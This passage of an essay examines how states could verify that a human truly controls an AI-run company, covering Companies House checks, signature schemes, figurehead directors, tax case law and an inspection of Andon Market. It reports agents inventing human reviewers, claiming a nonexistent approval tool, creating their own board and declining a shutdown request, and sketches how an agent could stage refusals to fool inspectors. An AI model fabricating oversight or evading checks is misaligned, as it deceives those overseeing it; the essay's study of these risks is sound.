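Since 18 November 2025, directors have had to verify their identities before they can form a British company. A new director of an existing company must verify before taking office, and new controllers have 14 days to do so. Existing directors had to verify by their company's next confirmation statement, the annual filing that confirms its details. Companies House (2025) warned that it would reject the filing if they had not.

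Most people can verify their identity for free through GOV.UK One Login, the government's login service, according to Companies House's *Equality impact assessment for identity verification*. Companies House accepts a biometric passport from any country, so Clara could verify herself from abroad. Britain can check the signature on a foreign passport's chip, but it usually cannot look her up in her own country's records. People can also verify at a post office or through an authorised provider, such as an accountant or a company formation agent, which makes the checks itself and reports the result to the registrar. Each person who verifies receives an 11-digit personal code, which they must supply for each of their roles. ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non compliance*, a notice from the accountants' professional body, reports that directors who are also controllers often forget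 to supply the code for their second role.

Companies House reported that 3 million people had verified their identity through One Login and 783,000 through authorised providers by the end of March 2026. It expected 6 to 7 million by November. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026), an article for a firm that sells verification, reported that only 55 per cent of directors and 42 per cent of controllers had told the registrar of their verified identity by the end of June.

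When the transition year ended, about 90 per cent of live companies had complied, and the registrar had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). One person can hold several appointments, so this total does not show whether the registrar reached its figure of 6 million people. The register once listed toddlers as owners, and the checks improved it by prompting more than 75,000 corrections to personal data.

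The next target is for every company to have complied, or to be on a suitable path to compliance or enforcement, by the end of March 2027. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reported that 88.1 per cent had complied by 11 November 2026 and another 11.4 per cent were already on such a path. The registrar could therefore meet the target by starting proceedings against the remaining 0.5 per cent, even if no more directors proved that they exist.

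Companies House began enforcement by sending 983,000 letters between November 2025 and May 2026, according to a freedom of information response cited in Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). In September, the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, secured its first convictions over identity verification. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that three directors were fined between £80 and £307, plus costs. One had signed accounts and taken part in board decisions while unverified, and completed the check shortly before appearing in court. Another had verified his own identity but had let her continue acting as a director.

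These were real people who had neglected a duty. The rule gave a court a reason to fine them, but it had not stopped anyone from running a company. If an AI agent had invented a director, there would be no such person to open the letters or come to court. Companies House plans to put notes on the public register where people have missed the deadline, and these may be more useful to a foreign official than the fines.

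Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, an analysis by a software vendor, identified 52,397 companies that were seriously late with their confirmation statement on 1 September 2026 but had not been similarly late a year before. By 19 September, 13,401 had caught up. Of the other 38,996, 33,675 had at least one director with no sign of verification at any company. These made up about 1 per cent of the private companies in the study. Shareflo suspects that many of these directors cannot verify because they are fraudulent. Some surely are, but a director who has died, emigrated or given up on a failed business would also show no sign of verification. The list would be a sensible place to start looking for invented people, but it is not an estimate of how many there are.

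Authorised providers are another weak point in the scheme. About a fifth of the people verified by March had gone through them, and they belong partly to the same trade that often failed to ask for identification in *Global Shell Games*. British providers must have an anti-money-laundering supervisor, and the registrar can suspend them. Another case in the annual report shows why this oversight is needed. The High Court wound up three connected firms after investigators found that more than 11,000 companies had been registered without proper checks. Companies House does not link those firms to the new scheme, but they were in much the same business as the authorised providers.

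Identity checks don't yet cover everyone. Spotlight on Corruption notes that the government has set no date for extending them to limited partnerships, companies that serve as directors, or the officers of companies that control other companies. If Harbour Lamps were a British company controlled by a foreign holding company, the holding company's officers would not yet have to prove that they exist. People who file documents on a company's behalf are also exempt for now, and their checks will begin in November 2027 at the earliest, according to ICAEW's *Companies House* (2026). Until then, the register can show that Clara is real even if nobody has checked who or what files her company's documents.

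A verified person can also be on the register without having authorised the entry. The law firm HSF Kramer reported that in March 2026 Companies House found a flaw in its online filing service that may have let logged-in users change another company's directors. The flaw may have been open for up to five months. ACCA's *Companies House WebFiling security breach* reports Companies House's statement that nobody had accessed passport details or other verification data. Companies House also believed that nobody could have exploited the flaw on a large scale. But during those months a stranger might have removed Clara as a director, or added a director she did not know, even if the state had carefully checked her face.

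In the year to March 2026, Companies House blocked 9,556 suspicious applications to form companies, about four times as many as in the year before. The increase could reflect more attempts, better detection or both. *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database* (Liang, 2026) reports that the agency joined the database in September. A British "verified" mark gives a verifying state decent evidence that the named person exists, but much weaker evidence that she knows what the company is doing.

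### Signatures that work abroad

The officials in the verifying state have no access to Clara's British login, so they need proof they can check from their own country. Most schemes for providing it use digital signatures. Clara has two matching keys, which are very long numbers. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. Her software combines the private key with the text of a contract to produce a signature, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature was made with the private key and exactly that text. Changing even a comma makes the signature invalid. The signature doesn't prove that the keys belong to Clara, so somebody the officials trust has to vouch that the public key is hers.

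The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is already a partial answer for companies. It is a 20-character code that accredited organisations issue under the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF). The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set up the foundation in 2014. The issuer checks the company's details against its local register and publishes them, along with any parent company whose accounts include it. The officials learn which Harbour Lamps they are dealing with, and perhaps its parent company, but not who the human owners are. The code carries no signature, so there is no key to hand over, and anyone can copy it onto a letterhead.

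The verifiable version, the vLEI, adds a chain of signatures. GLEIF signs a credential for each approved issuer, the issuer signs one for Harbour Lamps, and another ties Clara's key to her post as director. Before she receives it, somebody must check her identity and meet her in a live session, where she signs a random message to prove that she controls the key. When she later signs a warehouse lease, the landlord's software follows the chain back to GLEIF. It confirms that the lease has not been altered, that Harbour Lamps recognised Clara as its director, and that nobody has revoked her credential.

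This covers both her identity and her authority, which is more than a passport or a register entry can do. But the live session only tests who controls the key that day. If Clara gives the agent access to the key that evening, the agent's signatures will be as valid as hers, and the landlord will see her name on them.

The European Union's digital identity wallet starts from the person instead. It is a phone app that every member state must offer by the end of 2026, directly or through an organisation acting for it. The state signs a set of identity data and ties it to a key in secure hardware. When a bank asks who Clara is, she unlocks the wallet, which signs the bank's request and releases the details she agrees to share. The bank can then confirm that a particular state vouches for those details and that they were issued to this wallet. To prove she is a director, Clara would need a separate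 signed statement from a source such as the companies register. The wallets are also mainly for people a member state has already identified, so if Clara is from outside the EU, she may be unable to get one.

Of these tools, the wallet is the hardest to hand over completely to software, because the hardware is designed to prevent anyone from copying the key and a person has to unlock it. Clara could leave the phone and its PIN with a machine that presses the buttons, but it is much easier for her to approve all forty requests that the agent sends to her phone each day.

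Personhood credentials would answer the narrower question of whether the holder is human. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials, and then signs one for her. She can prove to a website that she holds a valid credential with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The website sees a pseudonym that stays the same whenever she returns but differs from those she has on other sites, so nobody can combine the sites' records to find out who she is.

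A state might accept this if it only wanted to know that some human stood behind Harbour Lamps, but it could not if it wanted someone to prosecute. The pseudonyms would let a companies register notice that the same anonymous human was fronting 400 companies, which would strongly suggest that she ran none of them. But two registers could not compare their lists, so a professional who spread her 400 companies over 40 countries would look like 40 people with ten companies each.

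People could also sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues propose to limit this with measures such as expiry dates. They also expect AI agents to present credentials to show that they act for a real person. Where a scheme allows this, software can legitimately use the key, so a valid proof does not show that a human is at the keyboard.

### A company with its own key

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes identifying the company through which the software acts, called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. The owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was on the public record. Delaware's draft instead requires the immediate owner of an AI-run company to be another legal entity.

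The company's AI manager would hold a private key with full power to spend its money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. A public registry would list the matching public key. The manager could give other agents limited permissions, called tokens, and the registry could publish the limits. Suppose Harbour Lamps is an A-corp, and its purchasing agent has a token for commitments of up to 10,000 dollars until the end of the year. The agent signs an order for 8,000 dollars' worth of lampshades. The factory's software checks the signature and the limit against the registry and accepts the order. It would reject an order for 12,000 dollars, but it might accept two orders for 6,000 dollars each unless somebody kept a running total of the agent's commitments.

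The factory would then have proof that Harbour Lamps was a registered company, that a key on its record had signed the order, and that the order was within the agent's authority. Harbour Lamps could not escape the contract by blaming a rogue sub-agent, because the law would treat every properly signed act as the company's own. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the key to the company and the company to its human owners. The factory would not usually see the owners' names in the credential. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a shop that accepts a valid card while the bank keeps the customer's details.

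None of this would prove that the owners could stop the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might withdraw the assets and wind the company up, but an AI manager with the full key could spend the assets first. They also call for revocable credentials, but don't settle whether a human must be able to revoke the manager's credentials. A verifying state would want the registry to list a second key, held by a human owner, that could cancel the manager's key at once. The state could then ask the owner to use that second key.

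The proposal does offer an answer to the problem of copies, which weakened Milei's case for punishing the company alone. A copy needs computing power to run, and it cannot easily buy any without a company that has assets. Arbel and colleagues conclude that seizing an A-corp's assets would deter the software as well as compensate victims. Deterrence would work only if nearly every seller of computing power refused unregistered customers and nobody gave the copy a new company and money.

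Arbel and colleagues admit the registry and its supporting infrastructure do not yet exist. Banks and suppliers would need software to query it. They also want the law to require AI agents to present credentials when they do significant business, and to require businesses to check them or risk sharing the liability. They doubt voluntary use would be enough, because a money launderer prefers an anonymous partner, and a pedestrian hit by an automated car has no chance to check the registry beforehand. Foreign states would also have to recognise one another's A-corps. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they criticise Argentina's bill for leaving out the registry and the keys and requiring only a label in the company's name.

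The cryptography would be the easy part. Web browsers already use similar methods to check websites billions of times a day, which is good evidence that a registry could handle the traffic. It is weaker evidence that a registry would prevent fraud, because a criminal's website can have a valid certificate. The certificate shows who controls the web address, not whether they are honest. An A-corp's key would likewise lead to whatever name was in the ownership record. If that name came from a careless formation agent, or from someone in Northern Ireland who had sold her details, the registry would pass on the mistake within milliseconds to anyone who checked.

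### Who was holding the key

Suppose the officials receive a lease with a valid signature from Clara's key. Clara may have visited the warehouse, negotiated the rent and signed the lease herself. The agent may have negotiated everything, and Clara may have just tapped "approve" on her phone in a supermarket queue. Or the agent may have signed by itself. The signature would pass the same test in all three cases, whether the key came with a vLEI or a wallet.

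Requiring a fingerprint or a fresh face check for each important contract would make it much harder for the agent to sign alone. It would also be a nuisance, which is why most systems ask for a face once and a password afterwards. But Clara would pass the check whether she had haggled over the contract or approved it in the queue. The check would show that she was present when the key was used, but not that she had chosen the warehouse or that the agent would have accepted a refusal.

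## Telling a real controller from a figurehead

Suppose Clara has passed every check so far. She exists, she is the registered director of Harbour Lamps, and the key that signed the lease is hers. She may still be a figurehead. To find out, the officials need to know what she would do if the agent proposed something she disliked, and ordinary company paperwork seldom shows this.

### A director for hire

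An AI agent that needs a human director can hire one. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, posted job listings and held phone interviews to hire shop staff, according to the launch announcement quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. An agent could advertise for a director the same way and offer 500 euros a month for light duties. The director would prove her identity, open the bank account and approve whatever the agent sent to her phone. If she became curious or frightened, the agent could let her resign and advertise again.

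Figureheads are a serious problem for any rule that merely requires a human somewhere in the company, as British law and Argentina's SIMOSO bill do, because plenty of people would take the post for a modest fee. Stricter paperwork would only raise that fee a little. Officials also cannot identify a figurehead just by watching how the director behaves, because a conscientious director with an excellent agent may approve everything for years, as a figurehead would.

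But a figurehead does have some power. The bank and the register recognise Clara as the director, so she could ask the bank to block the agent's payments. Most of the legal definitions treat control as an ability, so under them she may control the company even if she has never tried to. That depends on whether she knows how to cut the agent off, and whether the agent could have her replaced first. An agent that votes the shares of a parent company could dismiss her the same day.

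In answer to the objection, Dean Ball argues that a human proxy is acceptable if the proxy is truly responsible for the company and truly benefits from it. Invented figures show why a director with few assets may not be truly responsible. Suppose Harbour Lamps has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing 500,000 euros of damage that it cannot pay for, which makes the expected damage 10,000 euros a year. A wealthy director who had to cover it would want at least that much in pay, and would spend a few thousand on testing the lamps. A director with savings of 5,000 euros can lose no more than that, so her expected loss is only 100 euros a year. Her fee of 6,000 euros far exceeds that loss, and a safety test that costs more than 100 euros isn't worth her while.

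Ball's proxy would therefore need substantial assets or insurance. Insurance might work better, because an insurer with 500,000 euros at risk has good reason to ask who can switch the agent off. The threat of prison also works on directors without money, but most serious offences require some knowledge or fault, so a figurehead who knew nothing has a defence that a real manager lacks. The form of the proxy's benefit matters too, because a fixed fee rewards her for keeping quiet, while a share of the profits gives her a reason to pay attention, though not necessarily to stop profitable misconduct.

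A proxy who met all these conditions would normally refuse the job unless she could stop the agent, so her acceptance is some evidence that she can. The evidence is indirect, because rich people sometimes sign documents without reading them.

### How the law looks behind a title

Courts have long dealt with directors who take orders. English law distinguishes three kinds of people whom the register may misdescribe or omit. A nominee director holds the office on someone else's behalf, often a shareholder's. A de facto director acts as a director without a valid appointment. The Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person on whose instructions the directors are "accustomed to act", with an exception for professional advice.

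Suppose Walter wants to run Harbour Lamps without appearing on the register, and Clara agrees to be his nominee. If he attends board meetings and commits the company to contracts as though he were on the board, he is probably a de facto director. If he stays at home and telephones Clara, who regularly does as he says, he is probably a shadow director. Either way, a court can hold him to many of a director's duties, and Clara keeps hers as well. In Dorchester Finance v Stebbing (1977), the court found two non-executive directors negligent after they had signed blank cheques and left the business to a colleague. A director who gives an agent the bank password and never looks at the account is doing something fairly similar.

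These doctrines work less well if Clara takes her orders from software. A shadow director must be a person, which can include a company but not an AI agent. If Walter wrote the agent's instructions, a court could treat the agent as his means of directing Clara, like a letter he had sent her. If nobody is instructing the agent, there is no shadow director, and Clara is the only person the law can hold responsible.

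### Reading a document and signing it

Tax courts have the most experience of distinguishing people who make a company's decisions from people who only sign them. Under a rule that English judges developed and Australia adopted, a company can be resident for tax in the country where its central management and control are located, even if it was formed elsewhere. Companies therefore appoint directors in low-tax countries, and tax authorities try to show that someone in their own country makes the decisions.

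In Wood v Holden, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 2006, Mr and Mrs Wood wanted to sell their greetings-card business with as little tax as possible. Their accountants designed a series of transactions through a Dutch company whose sole director was a trust company belonging to a Dutch bank. The Revenue argued that the Dutch company was really managed from England, because its director had only signed what the accountants prepared. The documents did show that the accountants had planned each step and that everybody expected the director to agree.

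The court nevertheless sided with the Woods. It distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who dictates, and it found no evidence that anybody had dictated to the Dutch director. The director had considered the agreements before signing them, and the court held that a decision made with little information, or without much thought about the alternatives, was still the director's.

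The High Court of Australia reached the opposite result in Bywater Investments in 2016. The companies were formed abroad, had foreign-based directors and made money from Australian shares. They could produce records of board meetings held outside Australia, but the trial judge examined the documents, heard the witnesses and concluded that Vanda Gould, an accountant in Sydney, made the decisions. The High Court agreed that the boards had given up their role and mechanically carried out what Gould decided, so the companies were resident in Australia.

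In Esquire Nominees, an earlier Australian case, directors on Norfolk Island followed a plan that accountants had devised on the mainland. The court still accepted that the directors managed the company, because they would have refused to do anything improper or inadvisable. The directors in Bywater also did what an accountant wanted, but the High Court distinguished them because they would not have refused a bad proposal.

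Telling a real controller from a figurehead can be hard even with full evidence. In a British case about Development Securities, directors in Jersey checked that the parent company's plan was lawful and then approved it, although the plan made no commercial sense for their own companies. A tribunal held that the companies were managed from Britain, a higher tribunal disagreed, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal restored the first decision.

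All of these cases were about which person controlled the company. The tax authority could point to someone else, such as Gould, whose letters it could read and whom it could cross-examine. If software is behind Clara, there may be no such person, and the officials would have to show that she was rubber-stamping decisions without being able to show whose they were.

The Dutch director also had only a handful of agreements to consider, whereas Harbour Lamps' agent may send Clara forty requests a day. Nobody expects the director of a large retailer to approve every order of lampshades, so carelessly approving one proves little. Officials should concentrate on the decisions that a board would normally keep, such as who manages the business, how much it may borrow, and whether it continues. The distinction between considering a decision and rubber-stamping it still works for these. Clara can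 accept the agent's proposals and advice every time and still control the company, provided she would refuse if she had reason to.

### How often people say no

Recent research gives some reason to doubt that she would. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured that race up to 90 per cent of the time. In some conditions the bias affected even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

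Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. Half saw correct AI suggestions, and the others saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. Accuracy in the affected cases did not fall to zero, so the doctors must have rejected or corrected some of the faulty suggestions, but they accepted a fair number.

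Evidence from people who supervise agents at work is closer to Clara's situation. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure isn't an error rate. Anthropic's earlier *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users let the agent run without asking permission in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for beginners. Instead of approving each step, they watched for trouble and interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

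A high approval rate therefore cannot show that Clara is a figurehead. These studies do show that a human whose job is to approve things is a weak safeguard. None of them involved company directors. Directors have more at stake than research participants and more time than doctors, but they also receive a monthly fee that depends on getting along with the agent.

### Bank mandates, minutes and messages

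The officials can ask for several kinds of evidence about Clara. A bank mandate lists who may operate an account and how much each person can spend. The bank holds it and has no obvious reason to falsify it, so it is good evidence of who has formal power over the money. It does not show who uses the login. The bank's records of devices, times and payment software reveal more about that. If Clara's account approves payments every four minutes through the night, she is probably not approving them herself. The most useful entry shows who can change the mandate, because that person can cut off everyone else.

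Board papers, such as agendas, reports and minutes, should show what the directors knew and discussed. But the company writes and keeps them, and the taxpayers in Bywater lost despite their minutes. AI has made the problem worse, since a language model can invent five years of minutes in an afternoon, including disagreements between directors. Copies that an outsider, such as an auditor, received at the time are much better evidence, because the company can't have written them later for the inspection.

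Emails and chat messages are more spontaneous than minutes, and the other party usually has a copy. But an agent may mention humans in them who don't exist. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent that managed vending machines and had no human colleagues who set prices. When one of the company's founders asked who made sure prices were fair, the agent described a pricing and finance team. Asked for names, it gave four, including a compliance officer called Maria Chen, and said that at least two of them reviewed every change.

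The fabrication was visible in the agent's reasoning log, where the agent noticed that it had no names to give and then chose some. Another agent in the same report claimed to use a tool that stopped at Amazon's checkout until a human pressed the button, but no such tool existed. Both agents were giving the answer that would satisfy the person asking, and neither seems to have been trying to deceive a regulator. But such an answer would mislead an inspector who wants to hear about human oversight as much as a deliberate lie would. Officials should confirm that everyone an agent mentions exists, and read its logs as well as its messages.

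Logs have weaknesses too. Whoever operates the agent normally holds them and could delete or edit them before an inspection. They are also too long to read. Andon Labs used other AI models to search its logs for misbehaviour, and found that a model that saw only a short stretch often could not tell whether the agent was truthful. The company also expected that more capable models might learn to keep their real motives out of their written reasoning.

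### Rejected proposals

A record of refusals addresses the question the tax courts asked. In an example from Andon Labs, a customer who pretended to have a million dollars asked a vending-machine agent to obtain new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, and a human reviewer stopped it. The record shows what the agent tried to do and that a human overruled it.

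The company and its software supplier would usually hold such records. Their main weakness is that an agent can stage the refusals they document. It could send Clara one absurd proposal a month, such as buying goods the company has no use for, with a note telling her to decline it. Refusals are stronger evidence if the company lost something by them, if the agent argued for its proposal, and if an outsider saw the effects. A supplier who lost an order because Clara overruled the agent would be a good witness.

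If there are no refusals on record, officials can create an opportunity for one. They could arrange for five flawed proposals to appear among Clara's ordinary requests, without warning her or the agent. If she approved 93 per cent of requests at random, she would have a 30 per cent chance of rejecting at least one of the five, so one rejection is weak evidence of careful review. She would have only about one chance in 9,000 of rejecting four or more, so a pass mark of four would be hard to reach by luck. A careful director who notices 80 per cent of errors would reach it about 74 per cent of the time. About a quarter of such directors would therefore fail, and they should get a second try.

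The calculation assumes that Clara works alone. She could pass by showing each request to Walter or to another AI model. If officials noticed, they would discover either that Walter was a hidden human controller or that Clara was letting a different piece of software judge for her.

### Interviews

Officials can also ask Clara to explain the business, preferably in person and away from her phone. She should be able to say why the company chose this warehouse, what it nearly did instead, and what she would do if the agent stopped working tonight, even if she doesn't know the price of every lamp. A figurehead can memorise facts but will find it harder to explain choices she had no part in. Because officials keep the transcript themselves, an interview is more trustworthy than anything the company supplies.

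However, interviews favour fluent people, so a shy director who knows her company well may do worse than an actor with a week to prepare. Staff, suppliers and landlords can help, because they know who they deal with when something goes wrong. Interviewing the agent takes little effort and sometimes produces leads, but its answers need support from other sources, as the invented pricing team showed.

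### Asking the human to stop the machine

A live demonstration tests the most important power, the ability to stop or redirect the company, but an incident at Fortune shows that it needs some care. Before a conference in June 2026, the magazine's staff tested Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs. Vendo refused when one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

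The staff member was a customer, though, and an agent that shut down whenever a customer asked would be useless. Vendo had also rejected a forged letter that invoked senior Fortune staff. The previous August, Andon Labs had reported that none of its agents had refused maintenance or shutdown. Officials need to test whether the human can act without the agent's cooperation, and a request in a chat window tests only the agent's willingness to obey.

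Clara's demonstration might go like this:

1. The officials choose the day and the order at short notice, so that nobody can rehearse it.
2. Clara first redirects the agent, for example by making it stop selling a profitable lamp.
3. She then cancels its access to the bank account and the server herself, without asking it to log out.
4. The bank confirms that payments have stopped, and the officials watch for trading from other accounts.
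5. Clara, or someone she appoints, runs the company for several days without the agent.

Most companies could manage the first four steps without much loss. The last step would be expensive for a company with no staff, but it shows whether Clara can replace the agent or only switch it off.

A successful demonstration is strong evidence that she had the power that day. It doesn't show that she has used it before, or that nobody told her how to use it. Walter could have lent her the administrator's password for the morning, so the officials should also ask when she received it and who else has it. If she fails, she may have forgotten a password, which the officials can easily check by letting her try again. A company with a real controller should be able to fix the problem within a few days.

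### Records held by cloud and AI providers

The agent has to run on somebody's computers. A cloud company that rents out the server, or an AI company that sells access to the model, will usually know which account pays, who administers it and when they logged in. It may also have the agent's instructions and a history of who changed them. These records could reveal Walter if he wrote the instructions from his own account, and they come from a business with no stake in whether Harbour Lamps passes. If nobody but the agent has logged in for a year, that is a warning sign.

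The value of these records depends on how well the provider knows its customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) noted that American cloud companies then had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing power. They proposed such a duty, modelled on the checks banks carry out. Providers already measure how many hours each customer uses the chips, because they bill by usage, and they can suspend access at any time.

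Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered Harbour Lamps, because a lamp shop's agent uses very little computing power. The scheme applied above a threshold meant to catch companies that develop the most advanced models, and it excluded the computing power needed to run a finished model. Egan and Heim foresaw that an AI agent might try to rent computing power for itself, and suggested that providers check that their customers are legitimate legal entities. An AI-run company would pass that check because it is one. The provider would also have to ask who the human administrator is, and the agent could then name the same figurehead.

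Some records will not exist. Providers delete data, often for good privacy reasons. An agent that uses a freely downloadable model on a rented server leaves no prompts with any AI company. If the agent runs on a computer at the premises of the company being checked, it leaves almost no records with anyone else.

### An inspection of Andon Market

Andon Market is a good case to practise on because Andon Labs has published so much about it. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave the AI, Luna, a debit card and told it to make a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026, reprinted from the New York Times). They also decided against price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna.

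Luna did most of the remaining work. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. The results were mixed. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and it scheduled staff so badly that the shop closed for three days. By late April the shop had lost $13,000.

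An inspector who asked Luna about its authority would get a clear answer. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name on Andon Market's blog 13 days after the opening, describes Luna approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and schedule changes, all without human approval. It also describes Luna reporting a broken checkout tool to "the Board". Most of this agrees with the press reports, but the inspector would still want to meet the Board, because Andon Labs reported that one of the company's vending-machine agents had earlier created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

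The founders' statements need caution because Andon Labs sells the idea of autonomy, which gives it an unusual reason to understate human control. Harbour Lamps, by contrast, would want to exaggerate Clara's role. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the site of its investor Y Combinator, advertises organisations "without humans in the loop", and Petersson told the Fortune conference that the businesses had no human decision-makers. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) described the founders as free to sit back and observe. Yet in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders spoke of "monitoring every interaction, analyzing the traces". An inspector can give this admission more weight because it weakens the company's own sales pitch.

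Its account of a dismissal in August contains several such admissions. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but Luna no longer had the handbook in its memory. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs told Luna to search for the rules and "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. Company staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

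Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. The roles were the reverse of those usually found in the tax cases, since the software held the title of manager while humans chose the question, hinted at the answer and kept the final decision. The company conceded that Luna "needed a nudge from us", in a passage quoted by Pirate Wires (2026). One shop worker told Pirate Wires that his AI supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". The law firm Mintz (2026) expects courts to treat the people who "press the button" as the decision-makers, even if an AI system made the recommendation.

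An inspector can rerun an AI's decision under changed conditions, which no court could do with the directors in Bywater. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other AI models and found that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated. An inspector could replay it without the nudge to see whether Luna would have dismissed anyone. That requires complete logs and the same model, and the model may have changed. The Star reported that Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, but Stan named Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the screen in the shop read Claude Fable 5.2.

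The change of model is evidence of human control. Somebody, presumably at Andon Labs, replaced the model that acts as manager, and the shop carried on under the same name. Andon Labs also formally employs the workers and holds the lease. The inspector would most likely conclude that an AI agent makes most of the shop's everyday decisions, that identifiable humans can redirect or close the shop, and that they have already intervened in one important decision. Before signing the report, the inspector would still ask Petersson to cancel Luna's card and check whether the candle orders stopped.

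The conclusion would be much less certain if the founders moved the lease, the staff and the bank account into a new company, gave Luna the administrator's password and paid a stranger to be the director. Customers would notice no difference. The inspector would have no published account of the nudge, no access to the people who gave it, and probably no logs.

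## Getting evidence from another country

An inspector who wanted Luna's logs could visit Andon Labs in San Francisco and, if the company refused, ask a California court for an order. The officials dealing with Harbour Lamps have a harder job. Suppose the company is registered in one country, Clara lives in a second, the bank is in a third, and the agent runs on servers in a fourth. The verifying state has only the paperwork for a warehouse lease.

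International law generally bars officials from acting in another state's territory without that state's consent. Switzerland, for example, can imprison anyone who performs official acts there for a foreign state without permission, so an official who flew out to interview Clara without it might be prosecuted.

Harbour Lamps can solve much of this problem itself. Clara can tell the bank to release the mandate, and she can download the agent's logs and get on a plane. An honest company could probably collect everything in two weeks. The officials need foreign authorities mainly to find what a company has left out, such as a second bank account or Walter's login.

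### Whether the company exists abroad

A company exists because some state's law created it, so other states need a rule for whether to recognize it. Britain, the United States and many other countries apply the law of the place where it was formed. That law also governs the company's internal affairs, such as who may be a director, how members vote and whether members are liable for its debts. If Delaware allows software to manage a company, an English court applying this rule would accept that the software is the manager.

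Under the rival rule, traditional in Germany and several other continental countries, a company is governed by the law of its "real seat", which is roughly where managers turn their main decisions into daily business. A company formed in Delaware but run from Munich would fall under German law and fail to meet its requirements for forming a company. This rule works badly for AI-run companies, although it seems to favour the verifying state. An agent may run in three data centres at once and move to a fourth overnight, and if no human makes the decisions, the company may have no real seat.

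The Court of Justice of the European Union has greatly limited how member states can apply the real seat rule. In Centros (1999), a Danish couple formed a company in England, which required no minimum capital, and asked to register a branch in Denmark, where the minimum was 200,000 kroner. The company had never traded in England. Denmark refused to register the branch. The court held that Denmark had to register it even if the couple had chosen England to avoid the Danish minimum, though Denmark could still act against fraud.

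In Überseering (2002), a Dutch company sued a builder over bad paintwork on its property in Düsseldorf. Germans had bought all the company's shares, and the German courts decided that its real seat had moved to Germany. Since it had not reincorporated under German law, they held that it could not sue. The Court of Justice ruled that Germany had to respect the company's legal capacity under Dutch law. Protecting creditors, employees or the tax authorities might justify some restrictions, but not treating the company as non-existent.

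These cases protect only companies formed in a member state. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the real seat rule to a Swiss company run from Germany and treated it as a German partnership. Treaties can protect companies formed elsewhere. Under a 1954 treaty, Germany and the United States must recognise companies formed under each other's law, and in 2003 the same German court relied on it to recognise a Florida company. The treaty would probably also cover one of Delaware's proposed AI companies. There is no worldwide equivalent, because a 1956 Hague convention on recognising foreign companies never entered into force.

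Some American commercial treaties let a state deny most treaty benefits to a company controlled by nationals of a third country, though the state must still recognize the company. This exception would not cover a company with no human controller, since no country's nationals control it.

### Refusing to recognise a company

Under the public policy exception, courts in most countries can refuse to apply foreign law if the result would offend fundamental principles of their own law. A state whose own law bans companies with no human controller could invoke the exception with some credibility, at least where no treaty or EU rule prevents it. But the court would look at the result in the particular case. Making Harbour Lamps pay its lampshade supplier would not offend those principles, but letting the foundation above it keep the profits while an injured customer gets nothing might. A court could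 then withhold limited liability without denying that the company exists.

An EU state would find it harder to refuse a company from another member state. It would have to show that the measure served an important public interest, applied without discrimination and went no further than necessary. A rule that every company trading in the state must name a human able to stop it might meet that test. Outright refusal probably would not, because the Court of Justice rejected it in Überseering even as a way to protect creditors and employees.

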